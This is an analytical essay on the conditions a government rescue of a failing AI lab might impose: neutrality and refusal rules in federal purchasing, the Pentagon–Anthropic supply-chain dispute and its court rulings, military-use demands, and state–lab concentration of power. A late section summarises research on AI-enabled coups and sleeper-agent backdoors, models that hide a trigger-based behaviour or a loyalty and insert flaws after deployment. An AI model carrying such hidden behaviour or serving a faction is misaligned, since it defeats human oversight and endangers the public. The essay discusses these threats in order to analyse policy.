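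Ramsden and Loring add that developers build other refusals into the model, so a contractor may be unable to remove them even if its contract requires it to. In that case, the ban would have removed the safeguards a lab can adjust fastest and left those that take longest to change. The ban also conflicted with the duty to be truthful, because a vendor may tell its model to refuse questions on subjects where it is unreliable.

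The government had an understandable aim, which Ramsden and Loring describe as getting what it had paid for without interference from a vendor's commercial or political worries. A federal team that defends computer networks, for example, may need a model to explain an attack that the public version won't discuss. But the government could get this through an exemption for a named team and task, with the filter left in place for everyone else, without banning all refusals based on vendor policy.

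Even a rule that concerns only tone can have side effects. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company blamed a faulty update whose instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct". No government rule had required the change, and xAI withdrew the instructions within a day. But a lab ordered to remove a supposed bias could rush and make the same mistake. Mondaq describes a less visible risk, that officials might treat a company's tests for unfairness between demographic groups as forbidden ideology, which would discourage the company from running them.

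Some of the disclosure terms would help safety. Under the September clause, the vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its output less truthful. This duty addresses a real hazard and also applies to financially healthy vendors, and an investigator could check compliance by comparing the dates of the change and the notice. The clause also requires a means of human oversight and a record of the steps a model takes in multi-stage reasoning or actions, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Vendors must report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it.

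These duties have limits. The notices go to a contracting officer, who may know little about AI, and the vendor can send one after it has already made the change. The record summarizes the steps the system logged but doesn't explain the model's internal reasoning. A rescue could easily improve on the clause by requiring the vendor to notify a technical body, such as the government's AI testing center, before making a change. Vendors have already accepted the existing wording, so a lab in trouble would find it hard to call such a term unreasonable.

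The budget office's longer list of disclosures is useful because it lets an agency ask which outputs a vendor blocks and whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. An official could use the answers to look for "woke" filters, but the same answers would show whether the vendor had removed a filter against biological weapons or added a filter at Beijing's request. If the official has bad motives, disclosure does much less harm than a content rule, because the vendor can answer without changing its model's output.

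### Influence through shares, debt and approval

Governments have used shares, loans and merger approvals to influence speech in the past. The Chinese state takes "special management shares", usually about 1 percent, in subsidiaries of internet companies. Reuters reported in August 2021 that a state-backed firm had bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and named one of its three directors. A similar stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo cost 10.7 million yuan, or less than $2 million, which companies the size of ByteDance and Weibo didn't need.

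The Chinese example shows that a state can get a seat inside a media company while owning very little of it. But it is weak evidence that state investment caused the censorship, because China already regulates what all such companies publish. Its standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, with a focus on censorship, and requires developers to control those risks throughout a model's life, including by filtering training data, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the standard, notes that it also sets rules for how companies handle questions about China's political system and history. Developers have to satisfy the authorities to get a license, whether or not the state owns a share.

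The takeover of the Russian television channel NTV is closer to a rescue. NTV had criticized the war in Chechnya and mocked President Putin with a puppet show. Its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, was deeply in debt, and Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, had guaranteed some of his company's loans. In 2000 Gazprom repaid one of these loans, worth about $211 million, and demanded shares in exchange. In April 2001 Gazprom used its shares to replace NTV's board and managers, and many of the journalists left.

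The government also used criminal prosecution alongside the debt. Prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days in June 2000, and he then signed an agreement to sell his media company to Gazprom. An annex, which a government minister also signed, promised to end the criminal case. In *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had used his detention as part of a commercial bargaining strategy. The case therefore can't show how much Gazprom would have achieved with the debt alone, but it does show that a creditor can change a channel's coverage without writing a content rule, by becoming an owner and choosing new managers.

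The best American precedent is the film company Skydance's takeover of Paramount. The deal needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission because Paramount's network CBS holds broadcast licenses. Skydance promised to offer a range of political viewpoints, to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. The commission approved the deal in July 2025 by two votes to one. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview, though it said the settlement was unrelated to the merger.

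These promises resemble the neutrality principle, and they covered programs for the whole public. They show that an American agency will accept viewpoint commitments from a company that needs its approval, even when the company isn't failing. The new owners later made other changes at CBS News, including appointing a new editor in chief, but they may have wanted those anyway. An important legal difference is that the commission licenses broadcasters and must judge whether a transfer serves the public interest, while no agency licenses chatbots. But a failing lab that needed antitrust approval to be bought by a competitor could volunteer similar promises.

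### From purchasing rules to rescue terms

The purchasing rules are good evidence that officials want a say over political output and have contract language ready, but weaker evidence of how widely a rescue condition would apply. A buyer can limit its rules to the product it buys, as the budget office did when it left other people's use of AI out of its memorandum. Because a lender supports the whole company, officials could more easily extend a loan's terms to the public chatbot, even though the order advises them to be hesitant about regulating private models.

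The vendors' bargaining position also shaped the clause. Will reports that companies warned they might sell to the government through channels other than GSA. They had months to object over two rounds of comments, and the most any of them could lose on an order was the business and a capped amount for shutdown costs. If an agency ends a $10 million order for cause, the vendor owes at most $2.5 million of those costs. By contrast, the lab owners in the earlier bargaining example would lose $35 billion by refusing a rescue, and might have a weekend to decide.

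The March draft is therefore a better guide to what officials might ask of a failing lab than the September clause, which reflects what they could get from companies free to leave. The draft included secret tests, the refusal ban and a description of diversity programs as dogma. This prediction depends on officials having given way mainly because the companies objected. If Tillipman is right that the neutrality requirement was unworkable, GSA may also have learned that such terms are hard to write and enforce, which would be true in a loan as well.

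A rescue by the current administration would probably include some promise of neutrality, at least for the models that agencies use. The wording already exists, the promise would please the president's supporters, and the owners would give up little by making it. An explicit rule for the public chatbot is less likely because it would be conspicuous, users would test it within hours, and the lab or its users might challenge it under the constitutional limits on the conditions government can impose. Skydance's promises show that such a rule is still a realistic possibility, especially if the lab offers it and officials can call it voluntary.

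An unwritten understanding would be harder to detect. A government that appointed a rescued lab's directors could choose people who shared its views, as Gazprom did at NTV, and they could change the model's training without signing anything. The disclosure terms would give outsiders some chance of noticing, because a new system prompt or a removed filter would leave a record. Regular public tests like those Westwood, Grimmer and Hall ran could also show whether the chatbot's answers had changed after the new directors arrived, even if nobody agreed on which answers were neutral.

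## Whether a rescue would bring military and intelligence work at the expense of safeguards

A government that rescued a lab could demand military or intelligence work from it. The Pentagon spent the winter of 2025–26 trying to make Anthropic lift two limits on military use, which is good evidence of how hard officials might push. Anthropic refused, and its business survived. A lab that needed federal money to pay its bills would probably give in, and might not be able to undo the decision after it recovered.

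### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Neither side contested these facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the first of two rulings on the dispute that followed.

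The military's rules for using Claude were looser than the public's. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contract terms because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

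Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons for the company's limits on weapons and surveillance. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also objected that surveillance law is out of date and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The weapons limit resembles a safety condition because it addresses a specific hazard, and an outside tester could measure how often a model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. The surveillance limit is harder to test because much of the objection is to what a government could do with a system that works perfectly.

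### The ultimatum and the ban

The negotiations were already difficult when an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software supplier, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

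Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

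Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this boycott.

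Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But on March 4 Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but a court suspended most of the measures before anyone could see whether the estimate was right.

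### Two statutes and two rulings

Two statutes let officials exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the term differently in each. Challenges under one of them must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Law of 2010 for the Pentagon | Law of 2018 for federal agencies |
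| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the source might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Purpose | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
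| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the February and March measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that Congress had aimed Section 3252 at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, is not an adversary committing sabotage. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although Pentagon rules assigned it to the department's intelligence chief.

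Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. In his four-page assessment, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before they acted. But she agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

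A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState, he called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, and had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". On this reading, intentions don't matter because Congress wrote "any person" and required no bad motive. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably reach a different result under the narrower statute.

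The two courts disagreed more directly about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The majority noted that the Pentagon had never retaliated during the company's years of safety advocacy, according to a National Law Review guide for contractors. The ultimatum supports this account, since Hegseth tied the penalty to the contract two days before Amodei publicly refused. But stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated business does nothing to protect a weapons system, so the boycott supports Lin's account. Both courts could be right, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, while Lin also reviewed the president's order and the boycott.

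Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, argued that "manipulate" should cover only acts of subversion or deception because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. In an example from the contractors' guide, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could also count as a risk. The words "any person" give the majority real support, but it is hard to think of a software supplier that its reading would exclude.

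The ruling is not final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers nearly every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objected that the majority had excused the lack of notice as harmless. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe different threats. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the rehearing request.

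On November 18 the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases to base a forecast on. Meanwhile, contractors still cannot use Claude in Pentagon work, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider measures (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

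### The Pentagon's operational argument

An army has to know before a battle whether its equipment will work. If a supplier has trained a model to refuse some tasks, and officers can't be sure which ones, the model could refuse one during the fighting. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter essential technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

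The Pentagon had some grounds for concern. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles would not have time to wait for an answer.

Other parts of the argument did not last. Michael claimed that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude mid-operation. The government dropped this claim after the company explained that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

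The remaining worry was that Anthropic might hide a restriction in a future version of Claude. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, so they could miss the restriction. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Officials said Anthropic was different because they no longer trusted it.

The judges in the majority stressed how unpredictable these models are. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei cites the same unpredictability as a reason not to let Claude fire weapons unsupervised. An unpredictable model might shoot by mistake as well as fail to shoot when it should. Removing the contractual limit doesn't make the model more reliable, but it lets the military use the model where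 errors kill people. The military may sometimes be right to accept that danger, for instance if a base would otherwise be overrun.

The operational argument is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Amodei offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to force a lab to lift the limits.

### The threat of the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have put military and intelligence work ahead of safeguards. The government never carried out the threat, so no court decided whether the law can make a company supply a model without its usual restrictions or retrain a model that refuses.

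Lin treated the threat as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a danger, because the government would be unlikely to force a suspected saboteur to supply its software. This is a convincing answer to the claim of sabotage but a less convincing one to the worry about reliability, since an army can badly need a product and still doubt that it will work.

A solvent lab could challenge such an order in court, but officials dealing with a failing lab wouldn't need the act. They could make unrestricted military use a condition of the loan, and the owners would sign. The lab would then find it much harder to claim that the government had forced it to comply.

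### Refusing, suing and selling elsewhere

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon was only a customer. It stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and, by its estimate, billions more in revenue, but its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the ban.

In the earlier bargaining example, the owners of a failing lab could accept all three safety conditions and still give up another $10 billion. If lifting both limits on military use would cost them $4 billion because some researchers and customers would leave, they would accept that too. The same rescue could therefore bring both outside testing before each release and unrestricted military use.

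Going to court would help a failing lab much less than it helped Anthropic. Lin took 17 days to issue her temporary order and 171 days to reach a final ruling. The D.C. Circuit refused temporary relief after 30 days and decided the case after 200. A lab with a month's cash would have been bankrupt before either final ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the D.C. Circuit weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A lab facing bankruptcy might have had a better claim to temporary relief than Anthropic did, because the harm to it would not be contained.

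Even a quick court victory might not save the lab. Lin's temporary order stopped the government from punishing Anthropic but did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from it. A judge would probably be at least as reluctant to order a loan. If officials withheld the loan because the lab refused unrestricted military use, they could cite the D.C. Circuit's finding that excluding a company over an essential contract term is not retaliation for its speech. The lab would have a stronger case if officials also punished it, for example, by ordering contractors to boycott it.

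Selling to other customers would not free a rescued lab from depending on the government either, unless the new sales covered its losses. OpenAI can do without any single customer, but it expects to spend more than it earns for years. A lab in that position needs someone to fund its losses, and it would not need a rescue if private investors were willing to do so.

The government could also help create the need for a rescue. Anthropic had enough money to withstand its customers' alarm, but a lab already short of cash might not survive a month of it, and officials could then offer that lab a loan. There is no evidence that anyone planned this for Anthropic, but if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, officials can designate any supplier whose restrictions they dislike.

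Putting the Treasury in charge of the rescue would not reliably keep the Pentagon's demands out of it. Trump's order in February arose from a dispute over military contracts, and within days the State Department, the Treasury and the federal housing regulator had all acted on it. A president who wanted unrestricted military use could tell the Treasury to ask for it.

A rescued lab would have some protection against government demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and researchers who feel strongly enough can quit. A government that wants a working lab has a reason to listen to them. Once it has lent the lab billions, it would also lose money by letting the lab fail over a contract dispute. This gives managers some room to delay or negotiate, but probably not enough to refuse outright as Amodei did.

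If the lab gave in, it would have trouble reversing the decision later. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model that the military has already installed. A rescued lab could restore the limits in its next contract after repaying its loan, but it could not switch off the copy the military already had. Safety conditions, however, normally end when the company repays. A two-year loan might therefore leave the military with an unrestricted model and the public with no further right to outside testing.

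How much the public would lose depends on which lab needs the money, because a rescue can't remove limits that a lab has already dropped. OpenAI, the lab most exposed to a loss of funding, announced a Pentagon deal hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The two sides said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". His opinion is hardly neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had accepted a deal without needing a rescue, so a rescue might remove fewer safeguards there than it would have at Anthropic.

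If the Pentagon helped negotiate a rescue, it would very likely ask for the right to use the lab's models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's January order already requires that term in ordinary contracts, and officials fought a long court battle over it. The Pentagon would be less likely to ask the lab to train its models not to refuse military requests, because that would take more work and might damage the models. A government that distrusted the lab could still want such training.

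### Security work that adds safeguards

Some government security requirements make AI safer. In the name of national security, the same loan agreement might require a company to protect its model weights, which strengthens safeguards, and to allow unrestricted use of its models, which weakens them.

| Demand | Effect on safeguards | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Allow weapons that choose and attack targets alone | Removes a limit | Very little if the use is secret |
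| Allow mass surveillance of Americans | Removes a limit | Very little if the use is secret |
| Give the military new models first | None directly, but the hurry may shorten testing | Delivery dates, if the contract is public |
| Protect model weights from theft | Adds protection | Whether hired attackers can steal them |
| Let the government test for dangerous abilities | Adds a test | Whether testers got the model in time, and what they found |
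| Find and repair flaws in essential software | Reduces the harm a hacking model can do | How many flaws the software's makers have fixed |

Project Glasswing is a recent example of security work that adds protection. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, to use its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Before making Mythos available outside the company, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers. News reports that Lin cited in her ruling said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using the model. All this happened within weeks of the designation, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk.

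The project addresses the risk that a model that can find weaknesses in software will help criminals as well as defenders. Repairing the weaknesses before others get access to the model, or to something similar, makes it less dangerous when they do. Anthropic did this work while solvent, so the project is evidence that a government can get such help without a rescue.

But defensive work is hard to separate from offensive work. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it can exploit a software flaw instead of having it repaired. Lin's ruling doesn't describe how the agency used Mythos. A rescue agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the lab to report each flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time, even if an intelligence agency would rather keep it secret.

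A failing lab might need help to protect its model weights. Security costs money and attracts no customers, so managers trying to survive another month may cut it. Foreign spies might also find it easier to recruit employees who expect to lose their jobs. Even officials who care only about staying ahead of China would have reason to make a rescued lab protect its weights, because they want to stop China from stealing the best American models.

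## Whether a rescue would join state and lab in a lasting concentration of power

The ties a rescue creates between a government and a lab could outlast the emergency. In the worst case, the lab comes to expect more money, and the government becomes its owner, customer and regulator at once. Competitors fall behind, and officials get the strongest models before anyone else. The lab and the officials then protect each other, and neither shareholders nor voters can easily end the partnership.

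If each of these five developments had a 60 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 8 percent. The 60 percent figure is invented, and some of the developments would do harm without the rest. For example, early access for officials could be dangerous even if competitors kept up.

### Rescues that lead to more rescues

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that socialist governments covered the losses of state factories year after year, and he called this a soft budget constraint. A company with a hard budget constraint must cover its own costs or close, while one with a soft constraint can expect somebody else to pay. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the idea to market economies as well. Much of the harm comes from the expectation of help, because managers who count on it have less reason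 to control their spending.

A government can fall into this pattern without being foolish or corrupt. Suppose it puts $20 billion into a lab. Two years later the lab needs another $15 billion. With that money it would be worth $25 billion to the government, and without it nothing. Had officials foreseen this, they would have refused at the start, because $35 billion is too much to pay for $25 billion. But the first $20 billion is now gone whatever they do, and the second payment gains them $10 billion, so they pay. In general, a government that has already spent *I* will spend a further *F* whenever the result is worth *V* and

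*F* < *V* < *I* + *F*,

even though the whole venture loses money.

In a 1995 model of this problem, the economists Dewatripont and Maskin found that dividing the lending among several banks can harden the constraint, because each bank then finds a second loan less attractive. A government could copy this by making private lenders carry part of a rescue.

Past American rescues give mixed evidence. AIG received $85 billion in September 2008 and needed several increases within six months. In the 1980s, Chrysler repaid its guaranteed loans early, but it needed another rescue in 2008. GM's support, like AIG's, came in installments, and it cost taxpayers about $10.5 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Treasury sells rest of GM stock, ends bailout with $10.5-billion loss* (2013)). Two House Republicans complained that the GM rescue had taught big corporations to turn to the government after bad decisions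 (House Oversight Committee, *Issa and Jordan Statement on Treasury Exit of GM Stock* (2013)). But GM has not needed another rescue in the 13 years since the Treasury sold its last shares in the company.

A rescued lab would be more likely than GM was to ask for more money. GM went through bankruptcy, shed debts and soon made a profit. OpenAI's plan implies losses of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. If a government rescued it in 2028 without making it shrink, the company would probably ask for money again a year later.

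### Owner, customer and regulator

If the government took shares in a rescued lab, it would have a financial interest in a company it also regulates and buys from. Kalash adds that the government is the competition authority, and argues that it cannot credibly fill all four roles unless the agencies involved are strictly separated.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee much of the country's mortgage debt, show how far government roles can merge. The Federal Housing Finance Agency regulates both companies and, since 2008, has also been their conservator, with the powers of their directors and shareholders. *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table* (Wolak, 2026) reported that the agency's director, Bill Pulte, was due to become acting director of national intelligence as well on June 30, 2026. If one official held the equivalent posts for a rescued lab, that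 person would run the company, regulate it and oversee the intelligence agencies that use its models.

A government that owns part of a lab can still make money by fining it, but loses money if it imposes a costly delay. Suppose the Treasury owns 40 percent of a lab. A $5 billion fine lowers the value of the Treasury's shares by $2 billion but brings in $5 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. If a regulator delays a dangerous model and the delay costs the lab $5 billion, the Treasury loses $2 billion and collects nothing. A stake therefore discourages officials more from stopping a release than from fining the lab afterward, even though stopping the release is often the better safety measure.

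The best evidence that public ownership softens enforcement comes from environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities with private ones under two federal statutes. The government-owned facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. However, many of these facilities belonged to local governments, while state or federal agencies enforced the rules. In those cases, regulators were being lenient toward another public body, not protecting the value of shares their own government held.

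GM is a more direct example, but a less clear one. In 2010, when the Treasury was GM's largest shareholder, the federal road safety agency decided not to open a formal investigation into ignition switches that could shut off a moving car. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The agency had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, so ownership may not explain the 2010 decision, though the timing looks suspicious. Researchers have had no comparable AI case to study, so the claim that a government stake would soften AI enforcement depends on the government's incentive as an owner and on evidence from other industries.

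### What happens to competitors

Government support can help a lab take business from its rivals. Suppose private lenders would charge a struggling lab 10 percent interest on a $20 billion loan, but the government charges only 4 percent. The lab saves $1.2 billion a year, which it could use to cut subscription prices or hire its competitors' researchers at higher salaries. Officials might also steer federal contracts to it. Leicht accepts government help that benefits AI developers generally but worries when OpenAI appears to want special treatment over its competitors.

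But a rescue can preserve competition, depending on what would otherwise happen to the lab. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Suppose five labs divide a market and the second largest, with 25 percent, runs out of money.

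| Outcome | Market shares (percent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The lab survives with its old share | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
| The lab closes and its customers spread among the others | 40, 27, 20, 13 | 2,889 |
| The lab survives and grows with government favors | 45, 22, 15, 11, 7 | 2,899 |
| The largest competitor buys the lab | 55, 20, 15, 10 | 3,750 |

A rescue alone leaves the market less concentrated than a closure would. If federal favors then raise the lab's market share to 45 percent, the benefit to competition disappears. A sale to the largest competitor concentrates the market most, although it costs taxpayers nothing and the government might see it as the cautious choice.

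Leicht compares OpenAI's ambitions with those of the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s with subsidies and protective laws. As part of the rescue, the Tea Act of 1773 let the company undercut merchants in the American colonies, but another act that year required it to show ministers its correspondence about governing India. The company continued to govern much of India, under growing state supervision, until 1858.

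Foreign competitors would limit how much power a rescued lab could gain. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's influence over American models makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear sudden restrictions. A rescued lab could then dominate federal contracts and still lose customers abroad. That would weaken the partnership between state and lab commercially, but the customers who left would be using models not covered by any safety conditions in the rescue.

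### Who controls the strongest models

Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. They describe how a small group, which might include a head of state or the leaders of a lab, could seize power using loyal AI workforces, AI systems with hidden loyalties or exclusive access to powerful AI.

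A loyal AI workforce does work that people used to do and obeys a particular leader. If a president replaced soldiers and civil servants with AI systems trained to follow his orders, there would be no people in those jobs to refuse an illegal order. The AI would have to do most of the work reliably, and much of the soldiers' work would also require robots or autonomous weapons.

A rescue could make such a workforce more likely by removing a lab's right to insist that its models refuse some orders. The Pentagon's standard term covers only lawful uses, but a model trained never to refuse provides no check if officials claim that an unlawful order is lawful. The government could also buy obedient systems from another lab, so the rescue matters most when the failing lab has much better models than its competitors, or when they have also kept their limits. A condition requiring models to refuse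 clearly illegal orders from anyone, including the president, would make such a workforce less likely.

A model with a hidden loyalty appears to work normally but secretly serves a person or group. It might pass its tests and then, once the army had installed it, help a plotter disable other systems. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that part of this is technically possible. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The behavior depended on a simple trigger rather than loyalty to a person. Davidson and his coauthors also worry that models that help build their successors could pass on a hidden loyalty without further human involvement.

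After a rescue, officials could more easily have a hidden loyalty built into the lab's AI models if they had appointed its managers. They would still need engineers to do the work, and any of those engineers might expose them. A private lab's chief executive already has authority over the engineers and doesn't need Washington's help. Outside inspection of training records would make a hidden loyalty harder for either to arrange. A rescue might therefore reduce the danger if it required such inspection, but it would increase the danger if it put friendly managers in charge and classified their work.

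A small group with exclusive access to powerful AI could use it to plan a takeover, break into computer networks or design weapons while opponents worked with older models. The head start matters more when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a government that got each model 30 days early could use it for tasks about 19 percent longer than the public's models could handle. With a year's head start, the tasks would be eight times as long.

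Of the dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a rescue would most clearly increase the government's early access to advanced models. Such access is easy for a lab to grant, useful to officials and simple to justify as national security. It is also well under way without a rescue. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks when the public could not use the model. It also cites some reports that several AI executives now think the government expects early access to all advanced models. A rescue could turn that expectation into a long-term contractual right.

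Early access does not necessarily give one group exclusive power. An agency that tests a model for a month and publishes its findings gives everyone else useful information. But if only the White House and the spy agencies can use the model, Congress, the courts and the opposition party are at a disadvantage, even though the government has access. The number of branches and parties with access therefore matters more than whether the first user is public or private.

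### How the two sides might protect each other

A lab can have a good commercial reason to make the government a part owner. Kalash calls a small public stake "political insurance", because it may cost less than harsh regulation or a forced breakup. OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5 percent stake. If a breakup would destroy half of the company's value, that stake would be worth giving away to reduce the chance of a breakup by more than 10 percentage points. This calculation doesn't show what OpenAI intended, and the company may also want the public to share in its profits.

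A rescued lab would have more reason to please officials than a rich one offering shares, because it might need them to approve another loan. For example, it could quietly stop its chatbot from raising a subject that embarrassed them. Officials could ignore a safety violation that would make their rescue look like a mistake. Trump assured Nvidia's board that the company would not be punished if it rehired Jensen Huang, which shows that an administration may offer leniency in exchange for a decision it wants.

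Such partnerships can end abruptly. Anthropic went from winning a Pentagon agreement to facing a government-wide ban in about seven months. Leicht notes that Trump has often been quick to drop partners who become a burden, and that AI companies are unpopular, so an ambitious politician in either party might gain by turning on a rescued lab. The lab would be much less free to leave than the government, because it would need the money. Mutual protection is therefore a weaker part of the argument than privileged access, since a government can stop protecting the lab and still keep its access.

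### How long governments have stayed

The US government kept its stakes from the 2008 rescues for very different lengths of time. It acquired 60.8 percent of GM through the company's bankruptcy, held less than 14 percent by mid-2013 and sold its last shares that December, according to Gardner Web's *U.S. Sells Final Stake in GM*. It took almost 80 percent of AIG, later raised its holding to 92 percent and sold the last of it after just over four years. It still holds its stakes in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

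| Company | Start of control | Largest public share | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | July 2009 | 60.8 percent | December 2013 | About 4½ years |
| AIG | September 2008 | 92 percent | December 2012 | About 4 years |
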